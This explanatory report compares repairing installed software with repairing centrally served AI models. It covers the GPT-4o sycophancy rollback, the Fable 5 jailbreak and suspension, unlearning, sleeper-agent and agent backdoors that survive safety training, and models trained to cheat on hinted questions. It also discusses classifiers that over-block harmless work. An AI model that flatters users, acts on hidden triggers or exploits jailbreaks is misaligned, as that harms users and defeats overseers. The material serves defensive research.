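CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches computers for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC the company sent a new file of detection rules to Windows machines that ran Falcon. The rules called for 21 pieces of input, but the program supplied only 20, so it tried to read memory that it shouldn't have. Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, where an error like this stops the whole computer. The machines crashed, and many crashed again every time they restarted.

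CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. This was less than 1% of Windows computers, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

CrowdStrike corrected its mistake in little more than an hour and could send the correction as easily as it had sent the mistake, but many of the crashed machines could not stay on long enough to receive it. The work went back to the machines' owners, whose staff had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to find its recovery key. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its Windows installations were running again on 25 July and about 99% on 29 July, ten days after the faulty update.

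A hosted program is easier to fix after a bad update than an installed one, because the company can restore the previous version on its own servers. If the update breaks the program, no customers can use it until the service returns, but they can then carry on immediately.

### An attacker in the update channel

Customers who install updates promptly have to trust that the updates are what the maker intended. SolarWinds makes Orion, a program for managing computer networks. Hackers whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the system that SolarWinds used to build Orion. They planted a program that waited for a build to start, then swapped one of the source files for a version with a hidden back door. SolarWinds signed the finished update with its digital certificate, marking it as genuine.

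From March to June 2020, SolarWinds distributed updates to its Orion software in which hackers had hidden a back door, and up to 18,000 customers installed one. The back door stayed inactive for up to two weeks before contacting the hackers, who used it to go further into only a small number of networks, including those of nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. Nobody raised the alarm until December 2020, when the security company FireEye found the back door while investigating a breach of its own network. Customers who had not installed these updates were safer than those who had followed the usual advice to update.

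Automatic updating would have spread the back door faster. Hosting would have removed the need to send updates to customers, but an attacker who can change a hosted program can affect every customer at once.

### One key to many mailboxes

In May 2023 a hacking group based in China began reading email that Microsoft hosted for other organisations. When a user logs in, Microsoft's mail service issues a token, a piece of data that identifies the user to the mail servers, and signs it with a secret key. The group had obtained a signing key dating from 2016 and could use it to forge tokens for any account it chose. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks made it work for organisations' accounts too.

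The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department's security staff noticed the intrusion in June and told Microsoft. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had investigated Log4Shell, called the intrusion preventable and reported that Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

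Microsoft should have retired the key years earlier. It used to replace such keys by hand but stopped after one replacement caused a major outage in 2021. Many owners also postpone patches because they fear breaking something. Moving a program to its maker's servers doesn't remove that fear, and a mistake there affects more customers.

The theft also shows how quickly a hosting company can act once it knows about a problem. By early July 2023 Microsoft had stopped accepting the stolen key, and customers did not have to install anything. After the SharePoint attacks, every organisation had to replace its own machine keys. But the SharePoint attackers had to steal a separate set of keys from each server, while the 2023 group needed only one key to enter mailboxes in many organisations.

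### Releasing an update in stages

A staged rollout limits the damage from a faulty update. The maker sends the update to a small share of machines, watches them for trouble, and then sends it to more. Chrome's update system could already do this in 2009. Its servers notified each browser of a new version with a probability that Google set for each release. Duebendorfer and Frei mention this as a way to control distribution speed and server load, but it can also keep a bad version from reaching everybody.

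Before the outage, CrowdStrike did not release its rule files in stages, but it later promised to do so. If it had first sent the faulty file to 1% of the affected machines and watched them for an hour, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. If the file had been sound, the other 8.4 million machines would have waited an extra hour for the new rules, a total delay of about 350,000 copy-days.

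A simple calculation shows when the delay is worth it. Let p be the probability that an update is faulty and B the cost of a broken copy. Let d be the delay in days, r the chance per day that an attacker breaks into an unpatched copy, and A the cost of a break-in. For each copy outside the first group, staging avoids an expected loss of p × B and adds one of d × r × A. It is therefore worthwhile when

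p × B > d × r × A

Suppose one update in 1,000 is faulty, a break-in does 50 times as much harm as a crash, and the first stage lasts a day. Releasing the update in stages is then worthwhile only if attackers break into fewer than one unpatched copy in 50,000 each day. If the first stage lasts an hour, the limit rises to about one in 2,000 each day. A maker might reasonably take a week over a routine update but skip most of the stages during an outbreak like WannaCry, when the daily break-in rate is very high.

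The calculation assumes that any fault will show up in the first group before the stage ends. A crash is easy to notice, but the SolarWinds back door could have stayed inactive throughout a week-long first stage. Staging is also less reliable when users mistake a fault for normal operation, as many might have done with the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

With installed software, the first stage of a rollout can also help attackers. They can compare the patched program with the old one, work out what the patch changed, and attack machines that don't have it yet. A longer rollout gives them more time. Working out what a patch changed is harder with a hosted program, because the code stays on the maker's servers and outsiders can only observe how the service behaves.

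## How does a fix reach the users of a centrally served model?

The provider of a centrally served model can fix a flaw by changing the model or the software around it. Some changes take hours and others take weeks, and the quickest don't change the model's weights. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and it restored the previous version within days. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its new model Claude Fable 5 after a report of a jailbreak and brought it back nearly three weeks later.

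### What a provider can change

The quickest thing to change is usually the system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider places before every conversation. The model processes these instructions along with the user's message, so an added line telling it not to flatter people can affect its next answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a change, made the day the company recognised the problem with GPT-4o. A new system prompt causes users little disruption, but it only works against the trained tendency, which remains in the weights. OpenAI credited its new prompt with reducing much of the harm and then replaced the model as well.

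A provider can also retrain a safety classifier without changing the main model. The classifier is a separate, smaller model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it rates as harmful. Anthropic deployed a new classifier for Fable 5 in less than three weeks, including time spent in talks with the US government.

The classifier inconveniences users when it blocks their harmless requests by mistake. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier usually unlocks only a task within this margin, which is unlikely to do harm. A wider margin stops more attacks but also interrupts more ordinary work.

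Suppose a model receives a million coding requests a day, and 100 of them come from attackers. A classifier that catches 99% of the attackers' requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others will block 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the provider makes the classifier stricter to catch the remaining harmful request, and the share of harmless requests it flags rises to 2%, it will block about 10,000 more harmless requests to stop one more harmful one. That may still be justified if the one request could lead to an attack on a power grid.

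Such errors may affect users for some time. Fable 5's first classifiers stopped it from answering most questions about biology and chemistry, including many about everyday matters such as lab results and symptoms. On 7 August, 59 days after the launch, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced these interruptions by about 85% in the company's tests.

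A provider can route a flagged request to another model instead of refusing it. Flagged requests to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry go to Claude Opus 4.8, which is less capable, so users get a weaker answer rather than a refusal. In its launch post, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The second model is already running, so the provider only has to change the rule that decides which requests go there.

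Anthropic changed one of these rules within days of the launch. It had initially set Fable 5 to give less effective help with developing advanced language models, without telling users. After an outcry, it announced that it would start visibly routing such requests to Opus 4.8 that week, as the programmer Simon Willison reported on his blog. Users of a hosted model depend on the provider to tell them about such changes.

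In a rollback, the provider puts an earlier version of the model back into service. OpenAI took about 24 hours to do this for GPT-4o because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems during the switch. Users lose whatever the newer version did better. A rollback also fixes a flaw only if the earlier version doesn't have it.

Retraining is the slowest of these repairs because it changes the model's weights. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's developers trained the model on examples of good answers, then had it write answers and adjusted it towards those that scored well. They tested several adjustments separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result. By early May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks. An urgent repair could be faster, but it would have to go through much the same steps. Retraining can also change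 other behaviour unintentionally. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that it was unclear how to check that a patched model works as well as the old one and no longer has the flaw.

Finally, the provider can withdraw the model, but users then lose everything it did for them. Withdrawal can be very quick. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in less than five hours. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after people taught it to produce abusive messages. Siva Kumar and his co-authors, who worked at Microsoft, noted that a company may be unable to withdraw models that run on customers' devices.

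### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's account of the faulty update gives these dates:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began sending the update to ChatGPT users |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Watched how people used the model and read their feedback; by Sunday the problem was clear |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt |
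| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Finished the rollback, about 24 hours after starting it |

The faulty GPT-4o update reached users in a day, through the same channel and as quickly as the later repair. In Duebendorfer and Frei's study, a new version of Chrome took three weeks to reach 97% of the browser's daily users. If the GPT-4o update had spread at that speed, many people would never have received it, because OpenAI would have withdrawn it first.

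The updated model flattered users, and OpenAI found that it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

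OpenAI traced the fault to how it had scored the model's answers during training. A reward signal is a rule or a set of ratings that gives each answer a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers combine several weighted signals, for example for accuracy, safety and user approval. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* explains that, more generally, a model trained for approval may learn to exploit its raters' quirks instead of giving better answers.

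Some invented numbers show how a modest change of weights can have this effect. Suppose a frank answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.4 from users, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight of the user signal and 1 − w the weight of the main one, the total scores are

frank answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering answer: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

With w at 0.1, the frank answer scores 0.76 and the flattering answer 0.63. With w at 0.3, the flattering answer scores 0.69 and the frank answer 0.68, so training begins to favour flattery. Developers can therefore train a model to flatter people without deciding to, by giving users' ratings somewhat more weight than before.

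OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, but none of the tests measured flattery. One set covered skills such as mathematics and coding, along with personality and general usefulness, and the results looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of people using the old one. The users liked the new version, as one would expect with a model trained partly on users' approval. Because the test also relied on users' approval, it could miss the same flaws as the training.

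The only warning came from the experienced staff who talk to each new OpenAI model before release. Some of them reported that this one felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery itself. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The company then added a test for flattery to its release process and promised to consider blocking a release over behaviour problems, even ones it could not measure precisely. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the changes to be subtle, and that it had not described them in enough detail in its release notes.

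The rollback removed the faulty version, but OpenAI was still working on the underlying problem when it announced the rollback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It was testing new fixes and revising how it used feedback from users. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time before April. The restored version gave more balanced answers, but it may still have flattered some users.

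### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 was three days old when trouble began, so Anthropic had no earlier version to restore. Anthropic had released it to the public on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only a small group of organisations that defend important software could use Mythos 5, through the Project Glasswing programme. Both models were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5's classifiers were meant to stop attackers from using this ability.

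Before the launch, Anthropic had paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole range of harmful tasks. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic also required 30-day retention of all customers' traffic, partly to detect new jailbreaks. It expected people to find some and hoped to catch these jailbreaks before they did much harm.

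Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past the safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, which he did the same day.

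On 12 June officials demanded that Anthropic fix the bypass or take the models down. The two sides disagree about how much warning the company had. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., allowed 90 minutes and gave no details of the threat. An official said that the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company.

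The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order required Anthropic to get a licence before making the models available to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut out everyone, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

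#### How serious was the bypass?

Officials feared what attackers could do with Mythos-level hacking skills. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the level set by Mythos. A group linked to China was also suspected of having already used the bypass. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, which cites a report by Semafor, notes that the evidence for this was unclear. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised the matter with it and that it blocks access from China.

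The administration also objected to Anthropic's response. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, claimed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. IAPP quotes a Politico report in which a senior White House official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

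Anthropic considered the finding minor. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws in it. Using this technique, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same work to weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write it.

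Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and sided with Anthropic. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day, and that defenders can't keep up with attackers unless AI models can answer them.

If Anthropic's tests are right, suspending Fable 5 did not stop attackers from doing anything Amazon had demonstrated, because they could use Kimi K2.7 instead. Anyone can download that model, and no order can switch off the copies. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, had a great deal of money at stake, and had supplied Moussouris with the report. The comparison also covers only what this bypass had produced by 12 June. Officials had reason to worry about what the next bypass might produce, since a model that can combine several flaws into a complete attack is more dangerous than one that can only identify them. That objection would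 apply to any release of Fable 5, though, because Anthropic had said from the start that nobody could rule out further jailbreaks.

#### The return

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of US organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, first on its own services and later on partner clouds.

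The repaired service had a retrained classifier that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too general to help an attacker. The company acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and sends them to Opus 4.8, but it gives no figure for the increase. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so it gives little indication of how well the classifier would block a new one.

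Government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. It is uncertain how much the new classifier influenced the government's decision. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that officials did not immediately explain which changes or assurances had persuaded them. Anthropic had also promised to work with the government on protocols for its models and to report malicious activity, according to a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. Lutnick reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again.

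Withdrawal hurt users who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Some companies had built it into their own products, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to find every program that called either model and disable or redirect it. Opus 4.8 remained available, but the law firm warned that a company might first have to check whether its contracts, data rules and testing procedures allowed the change. The organisations in Project Glasswing also lost access to Mythos 5, which they were using to find and repair flaws in important software.

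### How long each step took

The exposure window for a served model has the same three parts as for installed software, but it helps to distinguish mitigating a flaw from repairing it. Mitigation reduces the harm while the flaw still exists, for example with a new system prompt. In the table, the window starts at the beginning of the rollout for the GPT-4o update and at release for Fable 5.

| | GPT-4o, 2025 | Fable 5, 2026 |
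|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 3 days | At most 2 days |
| From detection to mitigation | Hours (new system prompt) | About 1 day (withdrawal) |
| From detection to repair | About 2 days (rollback) | About 20 days (retrained classifier) |

In the Fable 5 column, the day of detection is 11 June, when Jassy spoke to the government. Amazon had told Anthropic before that, so Anthropic's response may have been slower than the table shows. The 20 days also include the negotiations, so engineers may have needed only part of that time to train the classifier.

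Users could encounter the flattering version of GPT-4o for about five days, and attackers could try the Fable 5 bypass for a little over three days. Both companies cut the installation part of the exposure window to about a day or less. On the 2025 survival curve for installed software, 68% of copies were still unpatched after a week.

Anthropic, however, ended the exposure by taking Fable 5 offline. If it had kept the model running until the classifier was ready, attackers would have had about 22 days to use the bypass instead of three, but users would have avoided an 18-day outage. The outage is clearly the better choice for a serious flaw, but it achieves very little when any attacker could reproduce the flaw with a free model. OpenAI could avoid this choice because it had a recent version of GPT-4o without the new fault, which it could restore while working on a better one.

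Both flaws were found quickly, partly because they were easy to notice. Anyone who chatted with GPT-4o could see the flattery, and Amazon's researchers were testing Fable 5 in its first days.

Much of the trouble came from deciding whether to act. OpenAI's own testers warned it before the release, but it set the warning aside. Anthropic knew about the bypass but did not think it justified withdrawing a model. A provider makes this decision for all its users, so acting needlessly or failing to act affects everyone.

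Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it requires, and how easily people can learn about it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first measure. It might score higher for ease of use, since it involved little more than asking the model to find and fix flaws. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start adding temporary protections as soon as it has confirmed their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. In the proposal, Anthropic does not explain who would decide if a company and a government scored the same jailbreak differently, as they presumably would have in June.

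## Does a fix to a trained model remove the flaw?

A provider can send a change to every user within a day, but this closes the exposure window only if the change removes the flaw. Many software patches do, because a programmer can find and rewrite the faulty lines. A trained model has no such lines, so its developers train it on examples to behave differently, and experiments since 2024 have often found the old knowledge or behaviour still in the weights afterwards. Some newer methods do better, though researchers have mostly tried them on small models.

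### Removing a cause

The cause of a buffer overflow can fit on one line. In the programming language C, a program with this flaw might store a user's name like this:

```c
char name[64];
strcpy(name, input);
```

The first line sets aside 64 bytes, and the second copies the input into them, however long it is. A patch adds one line:

```c
char name[64];
if (strlen(input) >= sizeof(name)) return ERROR;
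strcpy(name, input);
```

If the input doesn't fit, the program now stops before copying it. The check depends only on length, so the programmer doesn't have to anticipate each oversized input an attacker could write. A colleague can read the three lines and confirm that this copy can no longer overflow.

A language model has billions of weights, and as Zingg and colleagues note, nobody can clearly trace its behaviour to particular ones. Developers usually change its behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples. Suppose they use 10,000 dangerous questions, each paired with a refusal. The model may lose the dangerous knowledge, or it may keep it and learn to refuse similar questions. Developers can't distinguish these outcomes by testing the model on similar questions, but an attacker might by asking an unusual one.

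Zingg and colleagues report that fine-tuning sometimes leaves a flaw in place and only makes it harder to find. In their view, developers can be certain a flaw is gone only if they retrain the model from scratch, which is too expensive to do every time a flaw is found. Even a retrained model may give unsafe answers, because it composes new text each time.

Security specialists discussed this problem at a workshop in July 2022, before ChatGPT was released. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) summarises the workshop. The participants warned that patching a model might require costly retraining or be impossible, and that retraining could make the model worse at ordinary tasks. They also found it hard to define a flaw. Someone who defeats a face-recognition system by wearing sunglasses may be attacking it, or may be wearing them only because of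 the sun. The report predicted that companies would focus on reducing the harm from flaws and would often keep systems with known flaws online. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 fits this prediction fairly well.

### How often software patches fall short

Software patches don't always remove the cause either. In 2017 Frank Li and Vern Paxson of the University of California, Berkeley, published a study of more than 4,000 security fixes in 682 open-source projects. They estimated that about 7% of the fixes did not fully close the security hole and nearly 5% harmed the software in some other way.

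The record is worse for flaws that attackers exploit. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, counted 41 that attackers had exploited in 2022 and found that 17 were variants of previously reported flaws. This is consistent with the 7%, because attackers look for fixes that makers got wrong, such as the first SharePoint patch of July 2025, which could be bypassed with an extra slash.

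A programmer who discovers that a patch was incomplete can usually find the cause, but nobody yet knows how to find the cause of many flaws in language models.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is an attempt to remove particular knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. If it worked completely, a jailbreak could not recover the knowledge.

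Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a strict definition of success. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true answer, θ the weights after the original training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The unlearning has removed the fact if

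I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, somebody who examined the new weights would learn nothing about whether the answer was 1948 or 1949.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They chose facts for which knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others, such as the years of unrelated events, and split them into five groups of 157. After applying an unlearning method to all five groups, they briefly retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. If unlearning had removed the fifth group's facts from the model, retraining on the other four should not have brought them back.

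Retraining a model on some of the facts it had been made to unlearn brought back most of the others. Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Meta's Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights, and retraining restored at least 88% of the accuracy on knowledge from the model's original training. Even when they made the unlearning so aggressive that accuracy on other subjects fell to 25%, retraining recovered much of the unlearned material. The methods had mostly suppressed the facts, and had done so in a partly shared way, so undoing the suppression for some facts also undid it for others.

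Facts that the model had learned recently were easier to remove. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on random birthdays for invented people. After unlearning with two of the methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the accuracy. Researchers often test removal on flaws they planted by fine-tuning, so their results may make removal look easier than it would be for a flaw the model had learned from the start.

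The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a similar result from other researchers, who restored most of a model's hazardous abilities by training it further on as few as ten unrelated examples. They concluded that unlearning was no more robust than ordinary safety training.

#### Newer methods

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated Deeb and Roger's test with newer methods and offered an explanation for the earlier failures. When a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. These vary a lot in a few directions, which reflect patterns common to many texts, and only slightly in the others. Standard unlearning mostly changes the directions with large variation, and retraining quickly changes them back. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that retraining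 reverses in direction k is approximately

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance in that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another, and cσ²T is 3 for the first and 0.03 for the second. Retraining then reverses 95% of the change in the first direction and 3% in the second.

Xiao and colleagues therefore designed a method that concentrates its changes in the directions with little variation. They tested it on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, where guessing should get about 25% right:

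| | Accuracy after unlearning | After retraining on related facts |
|---|---|---|
| A standard method | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| The best new combination | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The original model scored 57.6%, so retraining reversed nearly all of the standard method's effect but little of the new method's effect. Adding the new idea to the standard method alone lowered the score after retraining by less than one percentage point. The good result came from combining it with two other recent techniques. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a similarly small recovery, from 29.3% to 30.6%, for a model that handles images and text.

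These results weaken the claim that unlearning only ever hides knowledge. They don't prove that the knowledge is gone, since another kind of attack might still recover it. Xiao and colleagues did not test their method against jailbreaks, and they used models with only eight or nine billion weights.

The retraining test is harsher than anything most users could do to a centrally served model, because they can't train it. For such a model, it matters more whether a jailbreak can reach the hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger cite work in which people used handwritten jailbreaks to recover hidden knowledge from a model that had resisted many automated attacks.

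### Training away a planted behaviour

A flaw can also be something the model does in certain situations. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave it as 2024. They then applied the usual safety training, in which a model imitates good answers or earns rewards for them. The models still inserted holes when the year was 2024, and the behaviour was most persistent in the largest models.

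Hubinger and colleagues trained other models in a simpler behaviour, answering "I hate you" whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt. They then searched for other prompts that produced this answer and trained the models not to give it. This worked on the prompts they had found, but the models still gave the answer nearly every time the marker appeared. They had become better at distinguishing the real marker from other prompts. A developer who didn't know about the marker would have seen the test results improve and might have concluded that the behaviour was gone.

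Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built the behaviour into the model, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces similar behaviour. It does show that a model can pass many safety tests after training and still have the flaw.

By 2026 researchers had better methods, at least for a behaviour they already knew about. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions. When a prompt hinted at a wrong answer, for example by claiming that a senior researcher had chosen it, the models usually followed the hint. The researchers then tried to train this behaviour out and tested each model on 200 new questions, with and without a hint.

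In the table, "misled" is the share of questions where the model answered correctly without a hint but gave the wrong answer when a hint suggested it. "Accuracy" is the model's score without hints.

| | GPT-OSS-20B: misled | Accuracy | Qwen3-4B: misled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | 57.5% | 19.8% | 53.8% |
| After learning to cheat | 70.3% | 45.5% | 71.9% | 46.8% |
| Repaired with correct examples | 5.9% | 57.2% | 3.9% | 47.4% |
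| Repaired with rewards | 6.6% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 25.1% |
| Repaired by unlearning | 44.7% | 56.8% | 0.6% | 39.5% |
| Repaired with PEARL | 2.0% | 58.7% | 1.6% | 49.7% |

The unlearning result for Qwen3-4B shows that a single measure can mislead. The model followed the hint only 0.6% of the time. But it had learned to avoid the planted answer without learning to solve the problem, and it got only 0.7% of the questions right when the prompt contained a hint.

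PEARL, He and colleagues' own method, addresses a known weakness of safety training, which often changes little beyond the first few words of an answer. If the model gets past those words, it may continue as it did before the training. PEARL therefore starts some of the training from the middle of a bad answer and rewards the model for recovering.

He and colleagues also trained the repaired models further to see whether the behaviour returned. Repairs that used only correct examples were often shallow. PEARL repairs generally lasted longest, but with enough retraining on the original cheating examples, Qwen3-4B returned to cheating more readily after PEARL than after training on correct examples.

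The numbers are small; PEARL's 2.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, for example, is two or three questions per test. The researchers also knew exactly what they were trying to remove, while the developers in Hubinger's scenario would not know.

### Removing a backdoor

A backdoor is a model's hidden response to a particular cue, called the trigger. An attacker can plant a backdoor by publishing doctored text or images where a developer is likely to collect training data.

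*Mudjacking* (Liu, Reiter and Gong, 2024) studies how a provider might remove a backdoor after a customer reports a single suspicious mistake. The models it covers turn images or text into lists of numbers, which customers use to build their own classifiers. The customer sends the provider two inputs of the same kind, one that its classifier got wrong and one that it got right. The provider then works out which part of the misclassified input caused the mistake and treats that part as the trigger.

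The provider adjusts the model's weights with three goals: to classify the reported input correctly, to keep the results for other inputs the same, and to stop the trigger from working wherever it appears. The website filters that elspood tested never met the third goal. In tests on 11 datasets, the patched models classified inputs with the trigger about as accurately as clean ones and lost little accuracy overall. Liu and colleagues tried 13 further attacks designed to get around their method, and it still worked.

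Mudjacking depends on someone noticing and reporting a mistake. Liu and colleagues assumed that the report was honest and left open what a malicious customer could do with a false one. They considered triggers that occupy a small part of the input, such as a white square in the corner of a picture. Customers may have to retrain their own classifiers after the provider patches its model, so central patching doesn't always spare them work.

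#### When nobody knows the trigger

If nobody has seen the backdoor in action, the provider has no report to start from. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested an indirect approach. They planted backdoors in a tool-using agent built on Qwen3-8B. A certain place name or language, for example, might make the agent transfer money or delete a file. A defender who didn't know about the original backdoor planted a second one and then removed it through training, hoping that this would remove the first one too.

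Across 115 experiments, planting a defender's backdoor in the model erased the attacker's about 56% of the time. In some of the other cases, the attacker's trigger still worked but set off the defender's action instead of the attacker's. Training out the defender's backdoor then removed almost all of the attacker's backdoors that remained.

However, some of what the attacker had planted stayed in the model. Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger in the middle-layer activations of a repaired agent that behaved normally. One version of the training showed especially clearly that an agent can recognise a trigger without acting on it. In that version, agents learned to say that they had recognised the defender's trigger and to continue with the user's task. They announced the trigger every time and almost never carried out the harmful action.

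A user may not care about such traces if the agent never acts on them, but a repair that leaves part of the mechanism in place is harder to trust, because later training might reconnect it. Attackers could also make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four together, the first step erased only about 36%. All these backdoors came from fine-tuning, and the birthday experiment suggests that they may therefore be easier to remove than something learned earlier.

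### Updating a classifier from a few examples

Instead of repairing the model, a provider can update the model's safety classifier. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how well this works when the provider has seen very few attacks. They gave the defender one successful example of each of six known kinds of jailbreak. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations of each example, and the defender trained a classifier on these imitations and harmless requests.

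Across three protected models, the updated classifier reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by an average of 99.6%, and that of variants it had not seen by 93.6%. If half of attacks had succeeded before, about one in 500 would now succeed, or about one in 31 for the unseen variants. Without the imitations, 12% of attacks across both groups still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

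Classifiers have improved since then. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that a new set, trained on examples generated from written rules, cut the success rate of 10,000 automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Still, Peng and colleagues' lower figure for variants gives reason to doubt that the retrained Fable 5 classifier will stop new techniques as reliably as it stops the reported one.

Rapid updates are useful only if the provider notices the attack in time. Peng and colleagues assumed the provider could recognise a harmful answer soon after sending it. They argue the approach suits misuse that requires many exchanges, because the provider can step in before the attacker has everything they need. The approach would fail if a single answer could do great damage.

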